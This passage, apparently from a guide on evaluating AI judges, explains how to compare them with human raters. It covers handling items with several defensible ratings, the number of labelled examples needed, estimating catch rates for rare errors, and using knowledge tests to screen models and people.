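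AltRA-Test also works when different people rate different items, as crowd workers usually do. The tester repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the AI passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the human raters' agreement is 0.6, where 1 is perfect, the mixed group's agreement must be at least 0.56.

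Both tests use the human raters as the standard, so an AI that replaces careless raters may be just as careless. If the raters all prefer long answers, an AI with the same preference will pass easily. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, but high agreement doesn't prove the raters are right. The developer still needs a reason to trust them, such as their results on seed questions.

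### Items with several defensible ratings

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose six out of ten raters say a chatbot should not help a worried parent read a teenager's messages, and four say it should. If the tester counts the majority view as correct, a judge that says no scores 100% on this item and one that says yes scores zero, even though four of the ten raters agree with it. If the tester instead counts the share of raters who agree with the verdict, no judge can score more than 60%. A judge's score is then hard to interpret until the tester works out the highest possible score.

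Another method is to ask the judge what share of people would say no, and to score its answer as a forecast. If only a slim majority would say no, a judge that answers 55% understands the disagreement better than one that answers 95%, even though both lean towards the majority. Like the multiple-choice ethics tests, this measures how well the judge knows people's opinions.

Omar and colleagues also suggest testing each group of raters separately. In the example, an AI might agree well with the raters overall because most are parents, but badly with the teenagers. Separate tests would reveal this, but they need more ratings, and someone has to decide which groups count, which no test can settle.

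### How many labelled examples are enough?

For a judge with accuracy *p* on *n* independent examples, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 50% accuracy, 92 examples give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. At 80% accuracy, 100 examples give about 8 points, 400 give about 4, and 1,600 give about 2. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. With about a hundred examples, you can reject a bad judge but can't choose between two good ones.

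Testing both judges on the same examples helps, because only the examples on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose two judges disagree on 40 of 400 answers, and the first is right on 24 of those and the second on 16. The first judge is two points more accurate overall, but two equally accurate judges would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Even with 931 recordings, Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the best judging method was better than the second best for any of the five models. When a comparison is that close, the developer may as well choose the cheaper judge.

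When errors are rare, even a large random sample may contain too few wrong answers to measure precisely how often a judge catches them. If 5% of the tutor's answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 wrong ones. A judge that catches 16 of them has an estimated catch rate of 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The developer can get a better estimate by adding wrong answers, either found through students' complaints or written by a chemist, and reporting the results for right and wrong answers separately. The tutor's own errors are better where the developer can find them, because invented ones may be easier to catch.

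### Knowledge tests as a first screen

An expert has to label the examples for a judging test only once. After that, testing another AI judge takes little more than running it on those examples. Knowledge scores are already public for most AI models, but using them to exclude models from the test saves almost no work. A developer who still screens by knowledge score should set a low minimum, because several small models have judged better than much larger ones.

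The savings are greater with people, because every new rater must work through the trial batch and the company usually has to pay for that time. A short quiz on the chemistry the tutor teaches can exclude applicants who are unlikely to find the tutor's errors, and the hiring studies suggest that a quiz on the job's subject predicts performance better than a broader one. The company can then spend its money on a longer trial for those who pass.

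A knowledge test is most useful for screening judges that must rely on their own knowledge, and less useful when they have correct reference answers. It is a poor way to screen judges of tone or fairness. When nobody has labelled any examples yet, a knowledge score may be the only evidence available. A developer who needs a chemistry judge could then start with a model that scores well in chemistry and have a chemist check its first hundred verdicts. This would also provide the first labelled examples for testing other judges.
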